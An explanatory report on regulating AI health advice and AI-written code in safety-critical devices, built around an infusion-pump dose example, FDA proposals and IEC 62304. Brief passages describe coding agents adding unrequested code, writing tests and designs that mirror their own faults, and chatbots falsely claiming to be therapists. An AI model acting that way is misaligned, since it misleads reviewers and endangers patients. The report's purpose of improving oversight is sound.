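# Oversight of AI advice and of AI-written code in safety-critical systems

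## What is the difference between AI that gives advice and AI that writes code?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill. It sets the flow of drug pumps, moves the control surfaces of airliners and sends prescriptions from hospital wards to the pharmacy. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of it or built tools that generated it by fixed rules. Regulators in medicine and aviation spent decades settling what a manufacturer must do before anyone relies on it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write software, and they also answer questions about doses and symptoms. Both uses can harm patients, but the harm happens in different ways and different rules apply.

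*AI advice* here means AI output that a person reads and may act on, such as a chatbot's answer about a dose. *AI-written code* means conventional software whose source code came from a language model. The finished program need not contain any AI, and it can run without the model that wrote it. Some models suggest a line or two while a programmer types. Others work as *coding agents*, which write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input.

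### Adviser, component, tool

An infusion pump pushes a drug from a syringe into a vein at a set rate. AI could play three roles here. A nurse could ask a chatbot what rate to set, which makes the AI an adviser. The pump could contain a model that adjusts the flow as the patient's blood pressure changes, which makes the AI a component. Or a programmer at the manufacturer could use a model to write ordinary code that calculates the flow rate from a prescription, which makes the AI a tool that is not part of the finished pump.

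Most rules written with AI in mind cover AI that gives advice or is a component of a product. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, has cleared more than 1,300 devices that contain AI, but researchers found that only three had been evaluated for patient outcomes. Patients, clinicians and manufacturers have sent the agency hundreds of comments on generative AI in devices, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The FDA also has a special procedure for AI components, the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer agree with the agency in advance on changes it may make after clearance. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most makers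 of AI-enabled devices do not use one.

Guidance on machine learning in medical devices has little bearing on AI that writes code. In 2021 the American, Canadian and British device regulators published ten principles of good machine learning practice, covering topics including training data, test sets and monitoring after release. The consultancy Innolitics, in *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), points out that these principles govern how a manufacturer manages a model but don't address how anyone writes the code.

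AI-written code falls under the general software standards. For medical devices, the main one is IEC 62304, which grades software by the worst injury a failure could cause. For aircraft, it is DO-178C, which grades software by the effect of a failure on the aircraft and has separate provisions for qualifying the tools that engineers rely on. The requirements apply to the software and the evidence behind it, regardless of who or what wrote the code. *What Is “Vibe Coding” and Should I Use It*, advice to would-be manufacturers from the device-design firm StarFish Medical, says AI-written code must go through the same verification, inspection, version control and testing as all other medical software. *Vibe coding in medical devices*, a vendor's guide, separates a manufacturer's duties for a code assistant from its duties for AI features in the device.

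There is a decent argument for applying the same rules to human-written and AI-written code. A pump that overdoses a patient does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line, so the rules should focus on the fault. But rules developed for human programmers may depend on unwritten assumptions about them, such as that the author had read the code.

### One dose, two routes

Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The patient weighs 70 kg and the syringe holds 80 micrograms in each millilitre. The patient needs 7 micrograms a minute, or 420 an hour, and dividing by the concentration gives the pump's rate:

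0.1 × 70 × 60 / 80 = 5.25 mL/h

Seventy kilograms is about 154 pounds. If the figure 154 goes into the formula as though it were kilograms, the result is

0.1 × 154 × 60 / 80 = 11.55 mL/h

That is an overdose by a factor of 2.2. A simple limit on the flow rate would probably allow it, because the same rate is correct for a patient who weighs 154 kg, and hospitals do treat such patients.

Suppose a chatbot makes this mistake. A nurse pastes in the patient's notes, and the chatbot takes 154 for kilograms and answers 11.55 mL/h, perhaps showing its working. The nurse can see that the patient does not weigh 154 kg, and she may remember that the last such infusion ran at about 5 mL/h. She also has to key the number into the pump herself. She may still miss the error, especially at the end of a night shift, but she has the means to catch it. If she misses it, it reaches one patient. Other nurses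 may ask the same model the same question and get the same wrong answer, but each of them will see the answer before acting on it.

Now suppose a language model wrote the pump's rate calculation. The pump can take a patient's weight from its keypad, in kilograms, or from the hospital's electronic record, where some hospitals store weights in pounds. The generated code handles keypad entries correctly but doesn't convert pounds from the record to kilograms. Every pump with that version of the software has the fault. It has no effect until a pump receives a weight in pounds from a record, and then that pump runs at 11.55 mL/h. This can happen on any ward of any hospital that records pounds, though it may never happen at one that records kilograms. The nurse can read the rate on the display but can't see how it was calculated, and her hospital bought the pump partly so that she wouldn't have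 to do the arithmetic.

### What assurance would look like for this pump

*Assurance* is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that software is safe enough for its use. Engineers often present it as an assurance case, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system satisfies a defined set of claims. One claim for the pump might be that it delivers the prescribed dose whatever unit the patient's weight is given in.

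*Verification* is checking, by review, analysis, test or proof, that software meets its stated requirements. If the requirements include "convert weights in pounds to kilograms before calculating the rate", a tester can send the pump a record of 154 lb, which is 69.85 kg, and expect 5.24 mL/h. The pump returns 11.55 mL/h, so the test fails and the fault is caught before the pump ships. A reviewer might also spot the missing conversion by reading the code.

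But perhaps nobody wrote that requirement. The specification may require only that the pump calculate the rate from the patient's recorded weight. The code does that, and every test passes. *Validation* checks for this kind of gap by establishing whether the software is fit for its intended use. For the pump, that would mean trying it with real hospital records and real nurses. A better coding model would not necessarily help, because the fault is in what the engineers told it to build.

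*Traceability* means recorded links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Reviewers can use these links to find requirements without tests and code without requirements. The latter matters more than usual with language models. StarFish Medical lists undocumented code and invented functions among the risks of AI coding. A model might add a line that fills in 70 kg whenever the weight field is empty, so that the program does not crash. For a 20 kg child, the program would then calculate three and a half times the right dose. Nobody requested the line and no test covers it, but in a properly traced project reviewers can spot it because it has no link to a requirement.

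*Independence* means that someone or something other than the author does the verification. Suppose the model that wrote the rate calculation also writes its tests, and makes the same wrong assumption about units in both. The test then expects 11.55 mL/h, the code produces 11.55 mL/h, and the record shows a pass. A colleague working from the requirement alone would have calculated 5.24 mL/h. A second language model is much less clearly independent of the first, because two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

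Wei and colleagues see no path to certification under DO-178C and its industrial and automotive counterparts for vibe coding, the practice of describing a program in plain language and accepting what the model writes with little review. Code produced this way lacks the traceable evidence of correct behaviour that these standards require. Innolitics is far more optimistic and thinks such code can end up in an FDA-cleared device. It argues that "no code is inherently compliant", including code written by humans, because compliance depends on the evidence around the code. Innolitics makes its money taking devices through FDA review, so its confidence deserves some discount. Both consider raw model output unfit for release, and both would fix it by adding evidence. They disagree about how much work that takes and whether anyone will do it properly when the code itself took only an afternoon to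 write.

### Invisible to whom?

People often call AI-written code invisible, and the word covers several different situations.

Users cannot see whether AI wrote the code they rely on, just as they could never see which human programmer wrote it. A nurse cannot tell from an infusion pump's screen who or what wrote the rate calculation, and she would probably have little use for the information.

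The regulator mostly cannot see who or what wrote the code either. According to Innolitics, the FDA never sees the code in a submission, only the documentation, risk file and verification evidence that describe it. For the pump, the FDA would see a requirement about weight and a test result, and would learn what wrote the function only if the manufacturer chose to disclose it. Innolitics searched the FDA's public clearance summaries for mentions of development methods and found that some firms described theirs, but it suspects that many more use iterative development without saying so publicly. There is no obvious reason to expect firms to be more open about using language models.

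Sometimes nobody, including the developer, has read the code an AI wrote. Innolitics calls this "dark code". A developer who gives a coding agent a long task may look only at the agent's summary and the passing tests. Even when people read every line, they may not keep an *authorship record*, which lists which code a model wrote, which model it was and who reviewed the result. Coding agents often leave traces in a project's files, such as configuration files or a co-author's name on a change, but autocompletion in an editor leaves none. Without a record, a manufacturer that discovers a fault in AI-written code two years after release might want to recheck everything else the same model wrote and have no way to find it.

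Of these, only the developer's failure to read the code makes a fault more likely to reach a patient. The regulator's limited view and the missing records make it hard to establish after an accident whether AI authorship contributed to it.

### How much code AI now writes

The share of code written by AI across the whole software industry is unmeasured, as *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) makes clear. The closest to a direct count comes from GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code. Developers there propose changes through "pull requests", which others can review before the changes join the project. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 started as drafts by coding agents, up from 17% in March. This figure counts every pull request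 equally, regardless of length. The true share of pull requests is probably higher, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects.

Surveys give broadly similar figures. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) draws on answers from more than 15,000 professional developers, collected between May and July. The overall result was that AI generated 47% of new code (Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). Sonar, a vendor of code-checking tools, put the share at 42% of code committed in 2025, but its question included code that AI had "significantly assisted", and everyone in its sample already used AI at work. EconoTimes warns that figures with such different definitions and populations cannot be averaged into an industry-wide share.

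The companies that build the models are further along in using AI to write code. Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. This is poor evidence about pump makers, because Google has its own models and tools and can correct most web services soon after a fault appears. A device manufacturer that changes one function may have to repeat its tests, update its risk file and perhaps return to the regulator.

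There is less evidence on regulated products. In late 2025, RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software (the software inside devices), surveyed more than 200 people who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure in the US, the UK and Germany (Cox, 2025, *New RunSafe Security Report*). Design & Development Today's *Report Details AI and Security Gaps for Embedded Software* reports that 80.5% of respondents used AI tools in development and 83.5% had put AI-written code into production systems. It lists medical devices among the products that already run such code. About half the respondents called their use of AI moderate, and more than a quarter called it extensive (Help Net Security, *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*).

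The survey's figures are shares of people, so a respondent whose team shipped one generated helper function counts the same as one whose team generated an entire controller. Oddly, more respondents had shipped AI-written code than currently used AI tools. Some may have stopped using the tools, or the questions may have confused people. The survey does establish that AI-written code has reached production in these industries, but it doesn't measure how much of the code that sets a drug's flow rate came from a model. Innolitics provides a little direct evidence by describing its own practices for building FDA-regulated software with coding agents.

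The products RunSafe lists do not include aircraft, and there seems to be no comparable public figure for airborne software. Cars are the closest case with published research. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) found research teams using GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to generate safety-critical code in C, a language common in embedded systems. Developers usually generated code for a simulator first and kept a human expert in the loop. These findings describe research practice in mid-2025 and are weak evidence of what now runs in cars on the road.

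A manufacturer can also acquire AI-written code without using a coding agent. Device makers build on open-source components, which IEC 62304 treats as "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked a million repositories of critical open-source software and found that the share of contributions co-authored by an AI agent rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. A pump maker that bans coding agents could therefore still ship code they helped write, and a survey of its own programmers would not detect it.

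## How do regulators oversee AI that gives advice?

In the United States, the FDA reviews AI health advice only when the software that gives it is legally a medical device, which depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a device, whatever technology it uses, unless a statutory exclusion applies.

Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or speech, fits this system badly. A chatbot accepts any question, may give different answers to the same one, and can change when its supplier updates the underlying model. In August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should review devices that contain such models, in a 26-question discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

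The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices has no legal force. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and says that it changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance documents only years later. By that precedent, rules for generative AI could be years away. The new paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI* (2026).

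### The risk grid

The FDA would place each generative function on a grid with two axes, how independently the function acts and how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output. The least independent functions give information, such as a score for a patient's risk of heart disease, without suggesting any action. Functions at the next level direct an action, such as telling a patient to go to an emergency department. More independent functions take action under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent act alone.

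Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reviews the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Advising a patient on whether chest pain needs emergency care, or on how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin, ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. When no human is involved, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A chatbot that tells a nurse to run an infusion at 11.55 mL/h would presumably rank high on harm and in the middle on independence.

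Makers can't lower a function's rank by softening its language or adding "talk to your doctor". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output becomes more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". A long conversation can begin with general information and end with instructions, so the FDA would judge how it is likely to develop as well as how it opens.

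The FDA is also considering whether advice to patients carries more risk than the same advice to professionals, because patients are less able to tell when it is wrong. It raises a similar question about generalists and specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposes any presumption against tools for patients. It argues that a tool which collects points for a patient to raise at the next appointment is much less risky than one which recommends changing a drug today. That seems right, but the grid could already separate these cases, since only the second tool directs an action.

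The Chamber's stronger complaint is that the FDA gives no reliable method for placing a device on the grid. Two manufacturers of near-identical products could face very different regulatory burdens because they worded their descriptions slightly differently. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples. Covington adds that the FDA does not explain how the grid relates to its existing device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk).

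*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, independence stands in for probability, because nobody is there to catch the errors of a function that acts alone. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the probability of harm also depends on how often the model is wrong, which neither axis measures. The FDA would look for that error rate in testing.

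### Examining software like a doctor

No one can test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask. Medical schools and licensing boards have the same problem with doctors, so they test a sample of knowledge and skill and then supervise practice. The FDA proposes a similar method for generative AI devices and calls it a competency-based approach. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) reports that the agency cited two recent studies that described generative AI as "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device review.

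The first part is benchmarking, which means running the device through large sets of standard tests before it treats anyone. The FDA lists ten elements, and a manufacturer would test the ones relevant to its device.

| Group | Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger and escalating | Sending patients to care in time, without false reassurance and without sending everyone |
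| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, hidden instructions and gradual drift; refusing too much is also a failure |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where the evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Useful follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
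| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Wording that patients understand, empathy, coercive language, undue trust in the machine |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Stable answers across repeated runs, paraphrases and long conversations |
| Generalizability | Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
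| Agentic functions | Acting over several steps | Safe planning, noticing when a tool fails, human approval before irreversible actions |

A chatbot that mistook 154 pounds for 154 kilograms, as in the infusion example, would fail a well-designed quantitative test of unit conversion. The manufacturer would then have to fix the chatbot or explain why the failure didn't matter.

Manufacturers would have to test the finished product. A good score for the underlying foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which other firms build) would be weak evidence by itself because, as the law firm WSGR points out, the prompts, guardrails, document retrieval and user interface around a model all affect what the product does. Public benchmark questions may already be in a model's training data, or may have become so easy that every product scores near the top. The FDA therefore asks whether independent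 organizations could keep test sets secret and run some of the tests.

The FDA would want whoever marks the AI's answers to be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the foundation model's developer, and it would expect the same of a language model used as a marker. Innolitics welcomes the use of language models for this because physicians' time is expensive and a model can mark thousands of answers once experts have checked its marking on a smaller set. But models with different owners can still share a misconception, so the check by human experts is the main safeguard.

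The second part, clinical confirmation, tests the device closer to real use. Take a chatbot that advises patients with chest pain whether to seek emergency care. Its manufacturer could choose among five methods, which become more rigorous and expose patients to more risk as they go:

1. Run the chatbot on the records of past patients and compare its advice with what they needed.
2. Run it on current patients but hide its output from them and their clinicians, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
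3. Have trained actors play patients and talk to it.
4. Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases, with or without knowing which answers came from the machine.
5. Follow patients who use it in a prospective study, which might be a randomized trial.

The FDA says that not every device would need the last of these. It has not settled how many cases a manufacturer would need, or what the device should be compared with. The benchmark could be the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. WSGR notes that it could also be whatever care the patient would otherwise have received, including none. The choice could decide whether a product passes, because a chatbot that misses more heart attacks than a cardiologist might still help people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

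Lenz, who works on device regulation for a law firm, considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be essentially verification and validation under other names. She says acceptance criteria should follow from the requirements a manufacturer sets earlier, during design, but the FDA does not discuss how to write requirements for a product whose outputs vary and whose model keeps changing. The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would rather have each device tested on defined tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs escalation.

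### Less certainty before sale, more checking after

The FDA's paper suggests that the agency might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitored it more closely after release. The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring: rerunning the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the model changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift in the inputs and in the device's performance. The FDA also asks whether AI supervisors could do part of this work and, if so, how to evaluate them.

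Since 2024, Innolitics has pressed the FDA to accept monitoring after launch in place of some premarket testing. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a product in one population, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics works for manufacturers who would save money under this arrangement, but the statistical part of its argument is sound.

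If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a study of 500 conversations has about a 5% chance of including even one such error. After release, the chatbot might have a million conversations, and clinicians who read a random 1% of them would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one error. But by then the chatbot would have given dangerous advice about 100 times, to people who never agreed to take part in a study.

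The trade is therefore easier to defend for functions low on the grid than for those near the top. It also depends on somebody doing the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the FDA's emphasis on monitoring, but that vendors do not always keep their products working well after sale. Lenz points out that FDA guidance already allows data gathered after release to resolve some doubts about effectiveness, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that guidance. She thinks the monitoring proposals might also require new legal authority.

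Monitoring is harder when a device maker uses another company's foundation model, because the model can change without any action by the device maker. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would confidentially give the agency information about the model's architecture, training data and known failures in healthcare. Device makers could then refer to the file without seeing it. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

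### What the FDA did not ask about

None of this appears to apply to AI-written code. Lenz sorts the 26 questions into five categories: risk assessment, premarket evaluation, postmarket monitoring, master files for foundation models, and agentic AI. None of them is about using AI to write a device's software. In the agentic category, the FDA is asking about devices that act in a patient's care. A coding agent also plans and carries out many steps, but it finishes its work at the manufacturer before the device reaches a hospital.

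The FDA's definition leads to the same result. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the definition covers devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". An infusion pump whose flow calculation was written by a language model contains no generative AI once it ships, so it falls outside the definition. A chatbot that calculates infusion rates might therefore have to pass a benchmark on unit conversion, but the FDA proposes no benchmark for the model that wrote the same calculation into a pump. The general rules for device software still apply to the pump.

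It isn't clear whether the FDA has ever cleared a generative AI device. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none with generative AI. An earlier MedTech Dive report said only that "most" authorized AI devices lacked it. Innolitics, however, cites a clearance (K253281, dated 23 December 2025) for a product from UpDoc, a company that uses AI to follow up with patients between visits. Both statements could be true. Innolitics describes the UpDoc product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, and the department may not regard the generative part as integral to the device. This is a guess, since neither side has published an explanation.

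### Advice that escapes device review

Much AI advice never reaches the FDA at all, for several different reasons.

Federal law excludes certain decision-support software for clinicians from the definition of a device because the clinician can check it. The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. For example, a nurse can notice that 154 is the wrong weight if a program displays 0.1 × 154 × 60 / 80 next to its answer, but not if it displays only 11.55 mL/h. The FDA's discussion paper leaves this policy unchanged.

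The exclusion makes sense if professionals actually check the program's advice. The law requires only that they be able to check it, which is easier to establish, but a nurse who has seen a program give a hundred correct rates may stop checking its calculations.

The law excludes wellness software from medical device regulation if its stated purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The boundary can be unclear in practice. In 2024, Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter products that gives users personal wellness recommendations based on their own data. The company told MedTech Dive that the feature did not need FDA review before release.

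General chatbots avoid review because their makers do not sell them as medical devices, even though people ask them medical questions. The decision-support exclusion exempts some clinicians' tools because a trained reader can check their advice, but that reasoning does not extend to general chatbots, whose readers often can't. A chatbot's advice on adjusting an insulin dose would rank high on the FDA's grid if a device maker sold the chatbot for that purpose.

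The rules also influence what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that many firms are choosing administrative work until the agency clarifies what it wants. Other companies have entered an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets them collect data from real use without premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

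### Oversight outside the FDA

American states have begun to make their own arrangements. In October 2026 Utah started a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of skin products, without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (2026), reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. This resembles the FDA's proposed trade, applied to a condition where mistakes should seldom be serious. The early approvals protect the first patients, but 100 cases are too few to reveal a rare error.

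The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed, in NPA 2025-07, how companies could show that AI that assists flight crews and air traffic controllers is trustworthy. These users are more like a nurse using a chatbot than a patient using one, because they have the training to question its advice, though a pilot may have only seconds to do so.

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems in all these industries. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This includes a chatbot that recommends drug doses, but not a conventional program that multiplies a dose by a weight, because that program follows a fixed formula and infers nothing. The Act bans some uses of AI, puts heavier duties on those it classes as high-risk, and requires that people know when they are talking to a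 chatbot.

Whether the Act covers a program should not depend on whether a model wrote it, although the wording leaves a little room for argument. The Act's preamble excludes systems whose rules were "defined solely by natural persons", so a lawyer could argue that rules written by a language model fall inside the Act. That reading would make any spreadsheet formula suggested by a chatbot a regulated AI system, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended. The Act does put duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, including models that write code, but those duties cover the model and not the code it writes for a device such as a pump.

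### Why advice gets the attention

A bad answer from a chatbot is easier to investigate than most software failures. The person who received it often still has the conversation, which shows the question, the answer and the product's name. Relatives can show it to a journalist or a lawyer, who then has an injured person, a company to hold responsible and an answer to quote. A regulator can put the same question to the same product. When a medical pump gives a wrong number, the patient has no such record and may never learn that software was involved. These differences affect which harms become public, regardless of whether advice or code causes more harm.

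Regulators have concentrated on advice. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI in devices, and its meeting a year later to generative AI for mental health. At the second meeting, according to MedTech Dive, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models reported using them for mental health, and said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

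But this attention has led to little control over the advice consumers get. Owens considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health, and patient advocates want the FDA to oversee these chatbots even when they aren't marketed for health. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), written for that year's meeting, gave estimates of tens of thousands of apps that monitor or support mental health, most of them sold as wellness products that the agency had never reviewed. The agency had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI.

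## What does IEC 62304 require of medical device code written by AI?

The FDA's plans for generative AI don't cover the pump's AI-written rate calculation, so the calculation's safety depends mainly on IEC 62304. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the standard in 2006 and amended it in 2015. The edition in force, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), combines the original text and the amendment. The standard is older than coding agents and has no provisions about them.

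IEC 62304 sets out tasks for planning, designing, writing, testing, releasing and maintaining software. Auditors judge compliance by inspecting the records of those tasks and assessing how the manufacturer carries them out. The manufacturer can choose its own methods and who does each task. The standard doesn't cover validation of the finished device, even if the device consists entirely of software. A manufacturer could therefore complete every task in IEC 62304 and still ship a pump that lacks a needed conversion from pounds.

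Standards like IEC 62304 are voluntary unless a regulator adopts them, according to AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the American edition of the standard. Manufacturers have good reason to follow IEC 62304 because the FDA recognizes it and accepts a declaration of conformity in place of some documents.

### How a manufacturer sets the safety class

The manufacturer must give each software system a safety class, A, B or C. Software that nobody has classified counts as class C.

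Software is class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the risk is acceptable once the manufacturer takes account of safeguards outside the software. If the risk is still unacceptable, the software is class B when the possible harm is a non-serious injury and class C when it is a serious injury or death. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, points out that manufacturers generally can't sell products with unacceptable risks, so the definitions of B and C are odd if read literally. They make more sense as descriptions of the risk before the manufacturer takes account of safeguards inside the software.

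The pump's rate calculation is class C, because an overdose of a strong heart drug can kill. The manufacturer could try to lower the class by adding an external safeguard, which IEC says can be hardware, an independent software system or a healthcare procedure. Each of these has problems for this pump:

- A mechanical limit on the flow would not stop the error in the earlier example, since some patients need that rate.
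- A second computer could recalculate the rate and stop the pump if the two results differed. The Johner Institute accepts this kind of safeguard if the second system has its own hardware. But two programs by the same coding agent might share the same mistake about units.
- A nurse could check the rate before starting the infusion. The manufacturer would have to show that this works, usually with usability tests, and it would be hard to show for a nurse who sees only the final number.

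A monitoring function inside the same software system can reduce the risk, but it can't lower the class.

The third safeguard, the nurse's check, is the worrying one. If an auditor accepted it as enough to make the risk acceptable, the rate calculation would drop to class A and the manufacturer could skip most checks of the code. Regulators already rely on a human reader to catch bad AI advice, and relying on the nurse in the same way would let the manufacturer avoid looking closely at AI-written code.

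A manufacturer can also divide a system into parts with different classes, if it can show that a fault in one part can't affect another. One way is to run the parts on separate processors with no shared resources. A cautious pump maker could then let a coding agent write the code for the screen that shows past infusions, but not the code that calculates the infusion rate.

### What each class requires

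Eidel (2022), in *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents*, lists nearly all the clauses with the classes they apply to. These are the main ones for code:

| Duty | Clauses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and verification plans | 5.1.1, 5.1.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning of standards, methods and tools | 5.1.4 | No | No | Yes |
| Procedure for avoiding common defects | 5.1.12 | No | Yes | Yes |
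| Software requirements | 5.2.1, 5.2.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | 5.3.1, 5.3.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed design | 5.4.2–5.4.4 | No | No | Yes |
| Unit verification | 5.5.2, 5.5.3, 5.5.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Additional unit acceptance criteria | 5.5.4 | No | No | Yes |
| Integration testing | 5.6.3–5.6.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| System testing | 5.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracing hazards to software causes and controls | 7.1–7.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
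| Configuration management | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Problem reports and their resolution | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A unit is the smallest piece into which the manufacturer divides its software, such as the function that calculates the flow rate. Configuration management means tracking versions and controlling changes.

For class A software, the manufacturer has to test the whole system against its requirements but does not have to review or test individual units. Before the 2015 amendment, system testing was also optional for this class. LDRA's *Verification of Medical Device Software in Compliance with IEC 62304 1:2006* (2023), a guide from a company that sells testing tools, uses the original text and lists system testing as required only for classes B and C.

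This gap mattered less when people wrote the code, because the programmer had at least read it. A coding agent can now write class A software that complies with the standard even if no one has looked at the code. That should be tolerable if the class is right, since class A software by definition poses no unacceptable risk. But a manufacturer that gets the class wrong no longer has the check that came with a person writing the code.

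The Johner Institute advises manufacturers to develop all their software to class C. It considers unit tests and detailed design a normal part of professional work, and calls the standard "the lower limit of non-professionalism". The institute sells training and consultancy on IEC 62304, but this seems like good advice for anyone using a coding agent, which also makes some of the extra documents cheaper to write. (A draft second edition would reduce the three classes to two.)

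### The rate calculation as class C code

Suppose a coding agent drafts the rate calculation, which the manufacturer treats as class C. The table shows the records the manufacturer would need and how using the agent affects each one.

| Record | What it covers for this function | Effect of using a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Development plan | Programming language, coding rules, compiler and the agent itself | Harder to keep accurate, because the model may change and programmers may use other assistants |
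| Common defects | Division by zero, overflow, values that were never set | Should also cover typical model errors, such as invented functions |
| Requirements | Convert pounds to kilograms; give no rate if the weight is missing | Little change if people agree on them before the agent starts |
| Risk file and traceability | Links from overdose to wrong unit, and on to the safeguard and its test | The agent can fill in links that look complete, so a person has to check them |
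| Architecture and list of outside components | Where the function sits and which libraries it uses | The agent may add libraries that nobody chose |
| Detailed design | Formula, units, rounding and behaviour on bad input | Much harder to produce honestly |
| Unit verification | Code review, acceptance criteria, unit tests and results | Much harder to produce honestly |
| Integration tests | A weight of 154 lb passing from the hospital record to the function | Little change |
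| System tests | Expected rate of 5.24 mL/h, result, version, date and person responsible | Little change if that person really checks the result |
| Release record | Version, known faults and why they are acceptable | Harder if nobody knows the code well enough to judge a fault |
| Change records | An approved request for each change, and its verification | Harder, because the agent may change other code too |
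| Problem reports | Cause of each fault, and trends across faults | Harder without an authorship record |

For class C software, the manufacturer must document a design "with enough detail to allow correct implementation" of each unit. This assumes that the design comes first. A coding agent can write the function in a minute and then write a design that describes it. The design will match the code, including its mistakes. If the code doesn't convert pounds to kilograms, the design will omit the conversion too, and a reviewer who compares the two will find no discrepancy. For the record to be honest, a person has to settle the design before the agent writes the final code. That might take an hour for a function this short, but a pump's software has many functions.

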